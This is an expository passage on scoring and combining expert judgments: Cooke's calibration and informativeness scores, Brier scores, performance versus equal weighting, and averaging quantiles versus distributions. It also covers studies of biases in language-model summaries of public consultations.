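I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where an empty interval contributes zero. It is zero when the two sets of proportions match and grows as they diverge. If the expert's probabilities are right and the N questions are independent, 2N × I approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score, called statistical accuracy, is the probability that this distribution gives a value at least as large as the one observed. It estimates how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly or worse through bad luck.

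The table gives the scores of four experts who each answered 20 questions.

| True values in the four intervals | I | 2N × I | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.105 | 4.2 | 0.24 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.511 | 20.4 | 0.00014 |
| 0, 0, 18, 2 | 0.693 | 27.7 | 0.000004 |

The third expert is badly overconfident, because half of the true values fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. For this expert, I = 0.5 ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.5 ln(0.25/0.45) ≈ 0.511. The last expert's ranges contained 18 of the 20 true values, the expected number, but every true value was above the median. A check that only counted values outside the ranges would not detect that this expert consistently guesses too low.

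Small differences between scores mean little. With ten questions, the most common number, the counts can't match the expected proportions exactly, and Hanea and Nane calculate that the best possible score is 0.83. They also compare two experts who gave identical answers to ten questions, except that four of the first expert's medians were exactly right. The rule counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the interval below it, so the first expert scored 0.39 and the second scored 0.83. Hanea and Nane therefore advise against ranking experts who score above about 0.05, but regard a much lower score as a sign of poor calibration.

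### Informativeness

The second expert in the table gave ranges that were probably too wide, but scored a respectable 0.24. Wide ranges can be well calibrated but of little use. For example, someone who gives 5%, 50% and 95% as the three quantiles for every question about a percentage would be perfectly calibrated if the true percentages were spread evenly between 0 and 100.

Cooke's second score, informativeness, measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a flat one. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, if known, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. A flat distribution would give each of the expert's four intervals a probability equal to its share of that range. If those shares are r₁ to r₄, the score for the question is

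0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

and the expert's informativeness is the average over all the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14. The uninformative expert who always answers 5, 50 and 95 scores 0. The score isn't simply a measure of width, though. Hanea and Nane show that quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15, because they put nearly half of the probability between 15 and 17.

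Informativeness doesn't depend on whether the expert is right, so anyone can raise it by giving narrow ranges. Cooke therefore multiplies informativeness by statistical accuracy so that accuracy dominates the combined score. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, notes that informativeness usually varies by less than a factor of three within a panel, while statistical accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude. Narrow ranges therefore can't make up for very poor calibration. Informativeness also depends on the other experts, since one extreme answer stretches the panel's overall range and makes everybody else look more precise, so analysts can't strictly compare it between panels.

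### Three-quarters of experts fail

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered calibration questions from their own fields. About three-quarters of the experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05, so a conventional test would reject the hypothesis that their probabilities were right. If all the experts had been well calibrated, only about one in twenty would be expected to score that low. In an earlier review of 33 of these studies, Colson and Cooke found that about a third of the experts scored below 0.0001.

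The experts' main problem was overconfidence. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) plotted where the true values fell in the experts' distributions and found that they clustered at the two extremes.

The share of experts who fail depends on the test. In *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) rescored the same 530 experts. On Cooke's test 27% passed, and on four other tests the share ranged from 17% to 62%, so at least 38% failed each one. Those four tests use the exact position of the true value within an interval, so the analyst has to assume a curve between the quantiles the expert gave. Changing the assumed curve cut the pass rate on one test from 46% to 17%. The two tests with the highest pass rates are also the least sensitive to overconfidence,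 so their results are weak evidence that the experts were better than their scores on Cooke's test indicate. Rongen and colleagues still recommend Cooke's test as the default.

All these figures assume that the questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) shows that when calibration questions are positively dependent, Cooke's score rejects well-calibrated experts too often. If five questions all concern the same unusually stormy winter, one mistake about that winter can produce five misses. One question can also surprise a whole panel. On two of the 16 calibration questions in the ice-sheet study, the true value fell on average at about the 94th percentile of the experts' distributions. The 530 failures and passes are therefore not independent of one another.

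Still, these problems seem unlikely to explain a failure rate so far above 5%. The finding shows that knowing a subject doesn't reliably make people good at judging how much they don't know about it. It doesn't show that laypeople would have done better, because the studies didn't test any. It also doesn't show that the experts were ignorant or that their best guesses were poor, because Nane and Cooke found only a weak relationship between statistical accuracy and how close an expert's medians came to the truth. A hydrologist may be the best person to ask for a central estimate of the water level and still give ranges that are much too narrow.

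Some experts were also consistently better than others. To test whether the differences were noise, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question among a panel's members, 1,000 times for each study. If it made no difference who gave which answer, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in about two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. This shows that good calibration carried over from one question to another within a study, but the test did not show whether it would last for years or extend to other subjects.

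### Scoring yes-or-no forecasts

"Will the water pass 4 metres next winter?" needs only one probability, and forecasters usually score such answers with the Brier score. It adds up the squared differences between the probabilities given to the two outcomes and what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the other. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) gives the case of a forecaster who puts 75% on an outcome that then occurs:

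(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

If the outcome had not occurred, the score would have been 1.125. A score of 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5.

The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports r, the expected score is

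2[q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²] = 2(r − q)² + 2q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is smallest when r = q. A forecaster who believes an event is 75% likely expects a score of 0.375 if they report 75% and 0.5 if they report 100%. Many plausible-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between the reported probability and the outcome, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.375 for reporting 75% and only 0.25 for reporting 100%, so people who understood the rule would learn to exaggerate their confidence.

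A scoring rule that rewards honesty doesn't necessarily give the best score to the best-calibrated person. Nane and Cooke imagine two forecasters who each predict rain on 1,000 days, using ten probabilities from 5% to 95% for 100 days each. For the first, it rains exactly as often as predicted at each probability. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days at each probability below 50% and on 99% of the days at each probability above 50%. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.18 against 0.34.

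Nane and Cooke treat this as a defect of the score, but the second forecaster can tell wet days from dry ones almost perfectly, a skill called resolution. Someone who had seen the record could read "45%" as "almost certainly dry", but anyone else would overestimate the chance of rain. An operator should therefore report calibration separately, alongside the overall Brier score.

### Training and practice in forecasting tournaments

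Training can improve these scores a little. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports experiments from four yearly tournaments between 2011 and 2015, in which the Good Judgment Project competed. The US intelligence agencies supplied 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to a control group or to training that took less than an hour. The training covered common biases, averaging and using comparison classes, which means starting from how often similar events have happened.

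Trained forecasters had better Brier scores than the control group in all four years, by 6% to 12%. In the second year, they averaged 0.34 and the control group averaged 0.39. Mellers et al. (2014) found that probability training, working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together improved both calibration and resolution.

The evidence on practice is more mixed. Taking part in an earlier year did not significantly improve people's scores, even though they could see their results and rankings. In the first three years, people who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, but in the fourth year the link was not significant. The tournament scored people on every day a question was open, so those who updated often may have done better because they followed the news rather than because practice had improved their judgment.

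Any panel could fit in an hour of training, but these volunteers were giving single probabilities for political events. Their results don't show whether the same training would help a hydrologist give wider ranges.

### Choosing calibration questions

General-knowledge questions are easy to find but make poor tests of calibration. Colson and Cooke cite research in which experts did no better on them than other people, and their scores did not predict how well they did on questions from their own field. Specialists should be able to reason about a good calibration question but not answer it from memory. In a study at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, one question was how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

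Hanea and Nane prefer questions about the panel's own subject whose answers will become available soon after the elicitation, because nobody can look them up beforehand. Their next choices are past results from the same subject, perhaps in an unpublished report, and future results from a related subject. Their last choice is past results from a related subject.

Ideally, test questions cover the same quantities the experts will be asked to estimate, and a study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes came close. Its nine experts answered 13 questions about fishing, wildlife watching and water costs in 2006, before the official figures came out, and then estimated many of the same quantities for 2025. All nine had strong credentials, but their statistical accuracy ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. Other panels have to use less closely related questions. No data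 existed for a parasite newly found in one species of oyster, so the analysts asked about other combinations of parasite and oyster.

Asking more calibration questions makes the scores more precise but tires the experts. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten, while Hanea and Nane advise at least 15 for a one-day workshop with up to 35 target questions. Ten questions can reveal only large differences in calibration. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 70% of the time has a 38% chance of missing at most two out of ten, while a perfectly calibrated expert has a 26% chance of missing two or more.

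Language models don't get tired, so an operator can ask them many more calibration questions than human experts. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports that when the models in a panel were weighted by Cooke's scores, raising the number of calibration questions from 5 to 50 per subject increased accuracy from 85.85% to 87.42%. But those were exam questions, and published questions may have been in a model's training data. New questions whose answers don't yet exist would be a safer test for models, as they are for people.

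The most serious objection to scoring experts on calibration questions is that those questions may not resemble the target questions. An engineer who judges next winter's water level well may be badly wrong about the level in 2056, which will depend on how fast the ice sheets melt. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that if something specific to the calibration questions caused the differences between experts, the results might not extend to the target questions. Skill doesn't always transfer even between related tasks. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles tended to be worse at judging how strongly two quantities depend on each other.

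Analysts can make the two sets of questions more alike by using the same format and asking about similar combinations of uncertainties. They can also get specialists to agree that the questions are relevant before anyone sees the scores. The time horizons still differ, and only the eventual answers can test whether that matters. A good score on next winter's questions is therefore modest evidence of good judgment about 2056. A very bad score is more informative, because someone who is overconfident about the near future has given no reason to expect better judgment about a more distant one.

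### What an aggregation system should record

A system can score people only if it saves their answers in a form that a later result can confirm or contradict. For each factual question, it should record:

- the exact wording, the unit, the closing date and the source that will settle the answer
- a persistent code for each person, so that answers to different questions can be linked without using names
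- the three quantiles, or one probability for a yes-or-no question, with the limits and stated confidence as originally given if it used the four-step question
- the time of the answer and what the person had already seen, such as a briefing, a draft or the group's median
- every revision, kept beside the first answer
- the true value, when it becomes known

The code matters because a calibration score needs many answers from the same person. If a consultation stores 20,000 unlinked comments, the people running it can't tell whether any participant is well calibrated.

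Written comments are worth keeping because they record people's reasons, but they can't replace numerical probabilities. If a resident writes that the barrier "will very probably hold" and it fails, her Brier score is 0.98 if she meant 70% and about 1.8 if she meant 95%. If a language model converts her phrase into a probability, that conversion determines her score, so the system should collect the number from her instead.

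An AI system that aggregates human judgment also should not give more credit to people who sound knowledgeable. Even colleagues in the same field, who have much more to go on than a few paragraphs of prose, are poor judges of one another's calibration. Colson and Cooke describe a review of six expert panels in which experts' rankings of one another matched years of experience and publication records but not performance. The review tested reputation, so applying it to fluent or confident wording is an inference. But wording is probably a weaker clue than reputation, especially now that anyone can have a chatbot polish an answer.

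## Weighting people by past performance

An analyst who has scored a panel's members can use the scores to decide how much weight to give each member's answer. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about whether giving the best-calibrated members more influence works.

### From scores to weights

In Cooke's method, an expert's raw weight is their statistical accuracy multiplied by their informativeness. Experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff get a weight of zero, and the analyst divides the remaining raw weights by their total so that they add up to 1. The table shows this calculation for three engineers, with a cutoff of 0.05.

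| Engineer | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.0002 | 3.0 | 0.0006 | 0 |

Engineer C gave the narrowest ranges but missed so often that C's weight would have been only 0.1% even without a cutoff. Suppose A, B and C put the chance of the water passing 5 metres in the next 30 years at 10%, 25% and 1%. The performance-weighted average is 15%, and the equally weighted average is 12%.

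The software tries each possible cutoff, scores the resulting combination on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cutoff whose combination scores best, so the analyst doesn't set it by convention. Here the candidates are A alone, A with B, and all three. If A alone scored best, A's answer would become the panel's answer. It is fairly common for one person to receive all the weight. This happened in about a dozen of the 33 studies listed in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017).

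The weights in the table are global, because they use each engineer's average informativeness and stay the same for every question. Item weights use the informativeness of each answer instead. If B is unsure what the barrier will cost and gives a wide range that scores 0.5, while A's range scores 1.5, the products become 0.05 and 0.60 and A gets 92% of the weight. Colson and Cooke see this as an advantage, because experts can reduce their own influence on questions they know little about.

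An engineer who understood the rule could also gain influence over a target question by giving an unjustifiably narrow range, without hurting their calibration score. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the method gives experts a reason to report honestly on each question. Cooke's proof that it rewards honesty applies to large sets of questions in the long run, so it doesn't rule out exaggeration on a single one.

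### Tests on questions that did not set the weights

Performance weights should do well on the questions used to set them, and on those questions they beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. Testing them out of sample is harder because the answers to the target questions rarely arrive in time. Analysts therefore split the calibration questions. With ten questions, they set the weights on eight, test the combination on the other two, and repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing eight.

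Roger Cooke and colleagues did this for 49 studies. Performance weighting had the better combined score (accuracy times informativeness) in 42 of them, and its score was on average 1.63 times that of equal weighting. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a count this lopsided less than once in five million tries. Cooke developed the method himself. The test code came from an earlier study by Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, in which performance weighting did better in 45 of 62 cases. Mazzuchi also co-wrote the 49-study review, so the two results are not fully independent.

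Performance weighting outperformed equal weighting because it was about twice as informative, which Cooke and colleagues equate with halving the length of a 90% range. If equal weights gave a range of 3.5 to 6.5 metres for the highest water level, performance weights might give about 4.2 to 5.7. Performance weighting had a mean statistical accuracy of 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weighting, and a perfectly calibrated source would average about 0.5.

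Which is better depends on the decision. A city choosing between a 5-metre and a 6-metre barrier would find the narrower range much more useful. If it mainly wants to avoid a range that misses the true value, these results are no reason to abandon equal weights. The accuracy figures are also rough, because an overconfident combination can easily pass a test of two or three questions.

Much of the gain came from panels with one outstanding member. The average ratio was 2.0 in studies where a single expert received all the weight and 1.4 in the others. It was 1.2 where even the best expert's accuracy was below 0.5. The tests also used global weights, but Colson and Cooke say analysts more often use item weights. Doing well on the questions that set the weights doesn't guarantee doing well on others. In a study of surgical procedures, performance weighting scored 0.61 on those questions, against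 0.36 for equal weighting, but did worse than equal weighting on the held-out questions, however many the analysts held out.

### Shuffling the panel

The random-scramble test, described in the previous section, checks whether the experts really differ. When Cooke and colleagues shuffled each panel's answers, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than that of 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, far more often than expected by chance.

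An example with two experts who each answer 20 questions shows why this is revealing. For one expert, the true values fall in the four intervals 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, which earns a perfect score of 1. For the other, the counts are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which scores practically zero, so their average score is about 0.5. If shuffling gives each expert half of the other's answers, both end up with counts of about 5, 5, 5 and 5, which scores 0.00014. Because mixing good answers with bad ones leaves both experts with low scores, a panel whose experts really differ should have a higher average score than its shuffled versions.

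The real panel's average was above the median of its shuffled versions in 42 of the studies. But Cooke and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of the panels may have no real differences between experts.

They also argue that the result refutes the assumption that equal weights are at least as good as performance weights, since shuffling leaves the equally weighted combination unchanged. That doesn't follow, because experts can differ in skill while equal weights still do as well, either because their errors cancel out or because there are too few questions to tell who is better.

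### Few questions and unstable weights

Scoring experts on only a few questions does cause ranking mistakes. In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Cooke (2013) imagines a severely overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. This expert has a 24% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated one on five questions, and still a 14% chance on ten.

The weights can therefore depend heavily on a few questions. In one nuclear safety study, on how material spreads in the atmosphere, there were 23 calibration questions, and two experts received all the weight, 77% and 23%. Removing a single question could lower the first expert's weight to as little as 41% or raise it to as much as 100%, with the rest going to the second.

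The weights in the 2018 ice-sheet study were even less stable. The test covered 20 experts and 16 questions, and the weights were recalculated for each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Only eight experts ever received any weight, and for seven of them it ranged from 0 to 1 depending on the questions used. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method in general but not any particular set of weights. The sea-level estimate may be steadier than the weights if the leading experts gave similar answers. An analyst can show whether it is by publishing the estimate for each set of weights, or at least the performance-weighted estimate beside the equally weighted one.

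Clemen was the first to test the method out of sample. He removed one calibration question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and predicted the missing one. Performance weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue Clemen had raised, but considered the test biased and illustrated the bias with a coin-tossing example.

Suppose one expert gives heads a probability of 80% and the other gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, so the combined probability of heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the other's weight, and the combined probability of heads rises to 68%. When the analyst then uses the combination to predict the removed tail, it gives tails a probability of only 32%. Removing a head instead causes the same mistake, with heads given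 only 32%.

The example exaggerates the problem because it starts from a perfectly balanced record. Across all the records a fair coin could produce, leaving out one toss gives an unbiased estimate of how well the others would predict a new one, at least if the analyst scores each toss separately. Clemen pooled the predictions before comparing them, so some bias may remain. Lin and Cheng later applied his procedure to larger collections and found that performance weighting was significantly better across 28 studies, but found no significant difference across 40. Colson and Cooke point to large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's figures and those in the original studies.

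### Why equal weights often do well

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *There is Data, and then there is Data*, argued that only experimental evidence could show whether unequal weights are useful. They doubted that anyone could build a reliable and valid measure of expertise on which to base the weights. Cooke (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, objected that their evaluation did not use the extensive public data on how experts perform.

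The existing studies make a fairer comparison than most observational data because an analyst can apply both kinds of weights to the same answers. But the studies nearly always test the weights on other calibration questions, which doesn't show whether calibration questions measure expertise on the target questions.

The best-known reason for caution comes from economic forecasting. In 2004 James Stock and Mark Watson named the "forecast combination puzzle", the repeated finding that simple averages of forecasts do better than averages weighted by past performance. A small calculation shows how this can happen even when some forecasters are better than others.

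Suppose two forecasters make independent errors that average zero, with variances of 100 and 150. If the first gets weight w, the error variance of the combination is

100w² + 150(1 − w)²

Suppose two forecasters make independent errors with variances of 100 and 150. The weighted average with the lowest variance gives the better forecaster a weight of 0.6, and its variance is 60. Equal weights give 62.5, so perfect knowledge of both forecasters' skill would reduce the variance by only 4%. Missing the best weight by d adds 250d² to the variance, so weights estimated from past forecasts beat equal weights only if they usually land within 0.1 of the best value. If the errors are normally distributed, that takes roughly two dozen past forecasts from each person. If the variances were 100 and 900, the best weight would be 0.9 and would give a variance of 90, compared with 250 for equal weights.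 A handful of past forecasts would then probably be enough to improve on equal weights.

Economists who study the same figures with similar models probably resemble the first pair, while Cooke's panels look more like the second. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, found that the best and worst experts in a panel generally differ in statistical accuracy by a factor of at least 10,000. Statistical accuracy measures how well experts judge their uncertainty, not how large their errors are, so the calculation applies only loosely. But a short test is still much better at finding the worst members of such a panel than at separating the best two. A cautious analyst could drop the experts with very low scores and weight the rest equally, although the tests above did not include that rule.

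### Whether a track record transfers

The tests above also compare answers that people gave in one exercise about one field. An operator who keeps records for years will want to know whether someone who did well on questions about elections should get extra weight on questions about floods.

The Good Judgment Project chose its best forecasters, called superforecasters, from a pool of more than 3,000 people based on their record of forecasting world affairs. Relying only on them is an extreme form of performance weighting that gives everyone else zero weight. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but also underestimated the pace of progress. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion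 in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

These results are a reason not to carry weights over to a new subject. They are weaker evidence about who will forecast AI best in future, because the forecasting errors were not independent. AI advanced faster than expected, and that one surprise could have made dozens of forecasts wrong. It would also have improved the scores of anyone who habitually expects fast progress. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, but weights based on this period would favour them just as much if progress later slowed.

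An operator can therefore keep a separate record for each subject and stay close to equal weights where a person's record is short. One rule gives the performance weight a share of n/(n + 20), where n is the number of relevant questions the person has answered, and the equal weight the rest. With ten questions, Engineer A's weight in the panel of three would fall from 0.67 to 0.44. The 20 is an illustration, and the operator would have to test other values on past questions.

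### Weights that nobody chose

Anyone can read a table of performance weights, dispute it and recalculate the answer with different weights. A language model that condenses 20,000 comments also gives some people more influence than others, but it doesn't produce a table of weights. To estimate these implicit weights, someone has to change a comment and see how the output changes, or compare the output with all the comments.

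*All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest measurement. The researchers had eight models summarize 182 real comments on US environmental rules, adding invented names and occupations to otherwise identical text. When a comment was attributed to a "street vendor" instead of a "financial analyst", its summary was about 1% less similar to the original and its language was about 0.7 school grades simpler. The effect appeared with every name and every model. Race had no consistent effect, and gender had none.

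One per cent is a small effect, and the models are no longer current, but an operator has no good reason to accept even a small effect when the occupation is irrelevant. Removing names and jobs before the model reads the comments should help. But when Kim and colleagues tried to remove identity details automatically, they had to make so many corrections that they ended up checking every comment by hand.

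Adding spelling and grammar mistakes to comments made almost no difference to how faithfully they were summarised, but comments with stronger arguments, clearer structure and richer vocabulary received more faithful summaries. The second finding is only a correlation, and a clear argument may simply be easier to summarise. Even so, a resident who explains a good point badly may have less influence than one who explains it well.

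*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) compared thousands of responses to a consultation on Canada's AI strategy with two official six-sentence summaries. Each response's coverage score was its similarity in meaning to the closest summary sentence. The average score was just over 0.5. After adjustment for other features of the text, the shortest fifth of responses scored about 0.04 lower. Assertive wording raised the score by about 0.02.

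Mahajan also counted about 16% of respondents as excluded, but the threshold was one standard deviation below the average, and roughly that share of any bell-shaped distribution falls below it. The differences between groups are more informative. In a group that distrusted technology and its oversight, 88% fell below the threshold, while nobody did in a group that wanted to build public trust in AI. Yet only 0.7% of a group sceptical of AI in education fell below it, so dissent can't be the whole explanation. The government had used several language models along with human reviewers, and the comparison can't show which of them caused the gaps.

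In controlled tests, models also represent unusual opinions less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test of 18 models on 1,000 opinions about tariffs. People who thought most Americans disagreed with them scored up to 0.08 lower for representation, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a related check, randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002. The researchers suggest that such people write with less confidence or clarity, which makes their opinions easier to overlook. A model trained on human ratings did the scoring, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's.

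The order of the opinions had no meaningful effect in that test, but it did in summaries of European Parliament debates. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) reports that when a model summarised the whole transcript at once, it under-represented speakers in the middle of the debate. Summarising it in stages fixed this, but the summaries were still less faithful to speakers of languages with less training data. An operator therefore can't assume that a result from one system holds for another.

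A model that judges text can also introduce implicit weights. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), model judges chose the longer of two summaries in about 74% of the pairs they decided, though the average difference was only 13 or 14 words. The longer summaries may sometimes have been better, and the study tested summaries of articles rather than public comments, but the result is still a reason to check for a length effect before letting a model rank submissions.

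Voting theory can make some of these weights visible afterwards. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) applies it to summaries made of selected statements. Each original statement is treated as a voter that approves the selected statements it resembles. Each selected statement counts as one unit of representation, divided among its approvers. If a system selects 5 statements from 100, a proportional share is 0.05 per original statement. If the comments of 40 renters resemble only one selected statement, and nobody else's comments resemble it, each renter gets 1/40, or 0.025, which is half a proportional share. The result depends on how similar two statements must be to count as a match, but the operator can publish that threshold and others can change it.

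### Unequal weights in a public consultation

Performance weights suit estimates of how high the water will rise, but not decisions about who should pay for the barrier. Residents can also contribute facts, such as how often their street floods, and the city could weight those reports by accuracy while counting everyone's preferences equally. But if it dropped every report from one neighbourhood because its residents scored badly, it could lose local knowledge that nobody else has.

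In US rulemaking, as Kim and colleagues describe it, the quality of arguments and the range of perspectives matter, not the number of submissions. A court can strike down a rule if the agency failed to respond to a significant comment. One engineer who finds an error in the flood model may therefore properly have more effect on the decision than 10,000 people who send the same letter. This is fair because the argument would have had the same effect if anyone else had sent it. The treatment of the street vendor's comment fails that test, as does giving a short comment less influence than a long one that makes the same point.

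Giving some replies more weight can make a consultation more equal, as in the earlier example where each renter's reply counted for more because few renters had responded. The city should announce such a rule before it sees the replies, because officials who choose the weights afterwards can pick ones that give the result they want.

The Living Library's *Can LLMs advance democratic values* summarises the argument that language models should stay well clear of formal democratic decisions but can strengthen the informal public debate around them. A consultation falls between the two, because it only advises but officials may cite its results to justify a decision. The city could let a model help find and group the arguments, but count how many people hold each view using a published rule that gives every respondent a known weight.

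## Combining numerical judgments into one estimate

After deciding how much weight each expert gets, an analyst still has to choose a rule for combining their answers, and different rules can give very different results. Suppose three equally weighted engineers estimate how many homes would flood if one of the barrier's gates stuck open.

| Engineer | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
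| Ames | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Brandt | 50 | 80 | 120 |
| Costa | 200 | 400 | 900 |

Five common rules turn these answers into the following estimates.

| Rule | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the medians | 180 | none |
| Median of the medians | 80 | none |
| Geometric mean of the medians | 124 | none |
| Average of the quantiles | 180 | 97 to 373 |
| Average of the distributions | 91 | 42 to 811 |

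Costa's answer of 400 pulls the mean to 180, more than twice what either of the others expects. The median would still be 80 if Costa had said 4,000, which protects the panel against a wild guess but gives Costa little influence even if Costa alone is right. The geometric mean, here the cube root of 60 × 80 × 400, lies between the two. It suits quantities that people tend to misjudge by a factor, such as guessing half or double the true value, but a single answer of zero makes the result zero.

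To average the quantiles, the analyst averages the three 5% values, the three medians and the three 95% values separately. The resulting range of 97 to 373 excludes all three engineers' best estimates.

To average the distributions, the analyst averages probabilities. Ames gives an 85% chance that fewer than 91 homes would flood, Brandt gives 62% and Costa gives 2%. These average about 50%, so 91 is the median of the combined distribution. Each engineer gave only three quantiles, so the analyst has to fill in the rest of each distribution. Cooke spreads the probability evenly between neighbouring quantiles, or does so on a logarithmic scale if the experts think in orders of magnitude. The table uses the first method and extends the panel's overall range by 10% at each end, but not below zero.

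### Averaging quantiles or averaging distributions

Cooke and colleagues call averaging quantiles "a very common and rather severe mistake", and illustrate it with two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 5 to 6, but both experts consider a value between 5 and 6 very unlikely, because the first sees only a 5% chance of a value above 1 and the second only a 5% chance of one below 10. Averaging their distributions instead gives each of the original ranges a probability of at least 45%.

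The width of a quantile-averaged range is the average width of the experts' own ranges, however far apart those are. If the second expert had said 100 to 101, the result would have been 50 to 51, which is just as narrow. An average of distributions does widen when experts disagree:

**variance of the averaged distribution = average of the experts' variances + variance of their means**

The variance of a quantile average is never more than the average of the experts' variances. Suppose two experts have bell curves for the highest water level, centred on 4 and 6 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Averaging their quantiles gives a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, while averaging their distributions gives a curve with two peaks and a standard deviation of 1.12 metres. Both results have a mean of 5 metres.

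*Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) argues for averaging quantiles, which gives a narrower distribution than averaging probabilities. If every expert is well calibrated, the probability average is too wide, because each expert's range already allows for being wrong and adding the disagreement between experts partly counts the same uncertainty twice. The quantile average did better on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, both when the probability average was too wide and when it was too narrow.

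Cooke (2022) replied in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* with results from 49 expert panels. On the panels' calibration questions, a test at the 5% level rejected the quantile average as statistically inaccurate in 28 studies, but the equally weighted average of distributions in only 2. The quantile averages were about twice as informative, but this extra precision came from overconfidence. In one panel, the average of distributions had a statistical accuracy of 0.88, while the quantile average scored about two in ten billion. In another, on IQ and earnings, the scores were much closer, at 0.70 and 0.45. Some experts' ranges did not overlap in both panels, and nobody could have predicted the difference in scores without knowing the true values.

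The two sides studied different kinds of forecaster. Most of the experts in Cooke's panels were overconfident, and averaging their quantiles gives a combined range about as narrow as their own. Results from other fields are mixed. In *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, Taylor and Meng (2023) cite some studies of electricity prices that favour one rule, some that favour the other, and a study of wave heights in which the two were about equally accurate. In *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, Yu, Taylor and Meng tested forecasts of Covid deaths and found that one rule can be better for the middle of the distribution and the other for the extremes.

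An operator with a record of past forecasts can test both rules on it. For a new expert panel without one, averaging the distributions is the safer default. Cooke's evidence comes from panels of that kind, and a range that misses the truth can lead to bad decisions.

Averaging quantiles makes sense when interpolating between estimates of two different quantities. In Cooke's example, an expert has estimated the width of a pollution plume 10 and 20 kilometres from its source, but the analyst needs the width at 15 kilometres. Uncertainty normally grows with distance, but averaging the two distributions can produce more uncertainty at 15 kilometres than at 20. Averaging the quantiles avoids this.

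### When the user wants only one number

The choice of rule also affects point estimates. On the salmonella question described earlier, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, but the true number was 200. Combining the experts' distributions instead gave medians close to 200, whether the analysts weighted the experts equally or by performance.

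Cooke and colleagues made the same comparison for 570 predictions from the 49 studies. Averaging the experts' medians typically gave an error 1.46 times that of the median of the equally weighted combined distribution, and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted one. The second figure probably overstates the advantage of performance weighting, because the weights were based on the same questions.

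A few enormous overestimates seem to explain much of the gap. The mean error, as a multiple of the true value, was 1,472 for the averaged medians and 3.8 for the equally weighted distributions. Outliers affect the geometric mean much less, and the geometric means of the same errors were 0.63 and 0.43, respectively.

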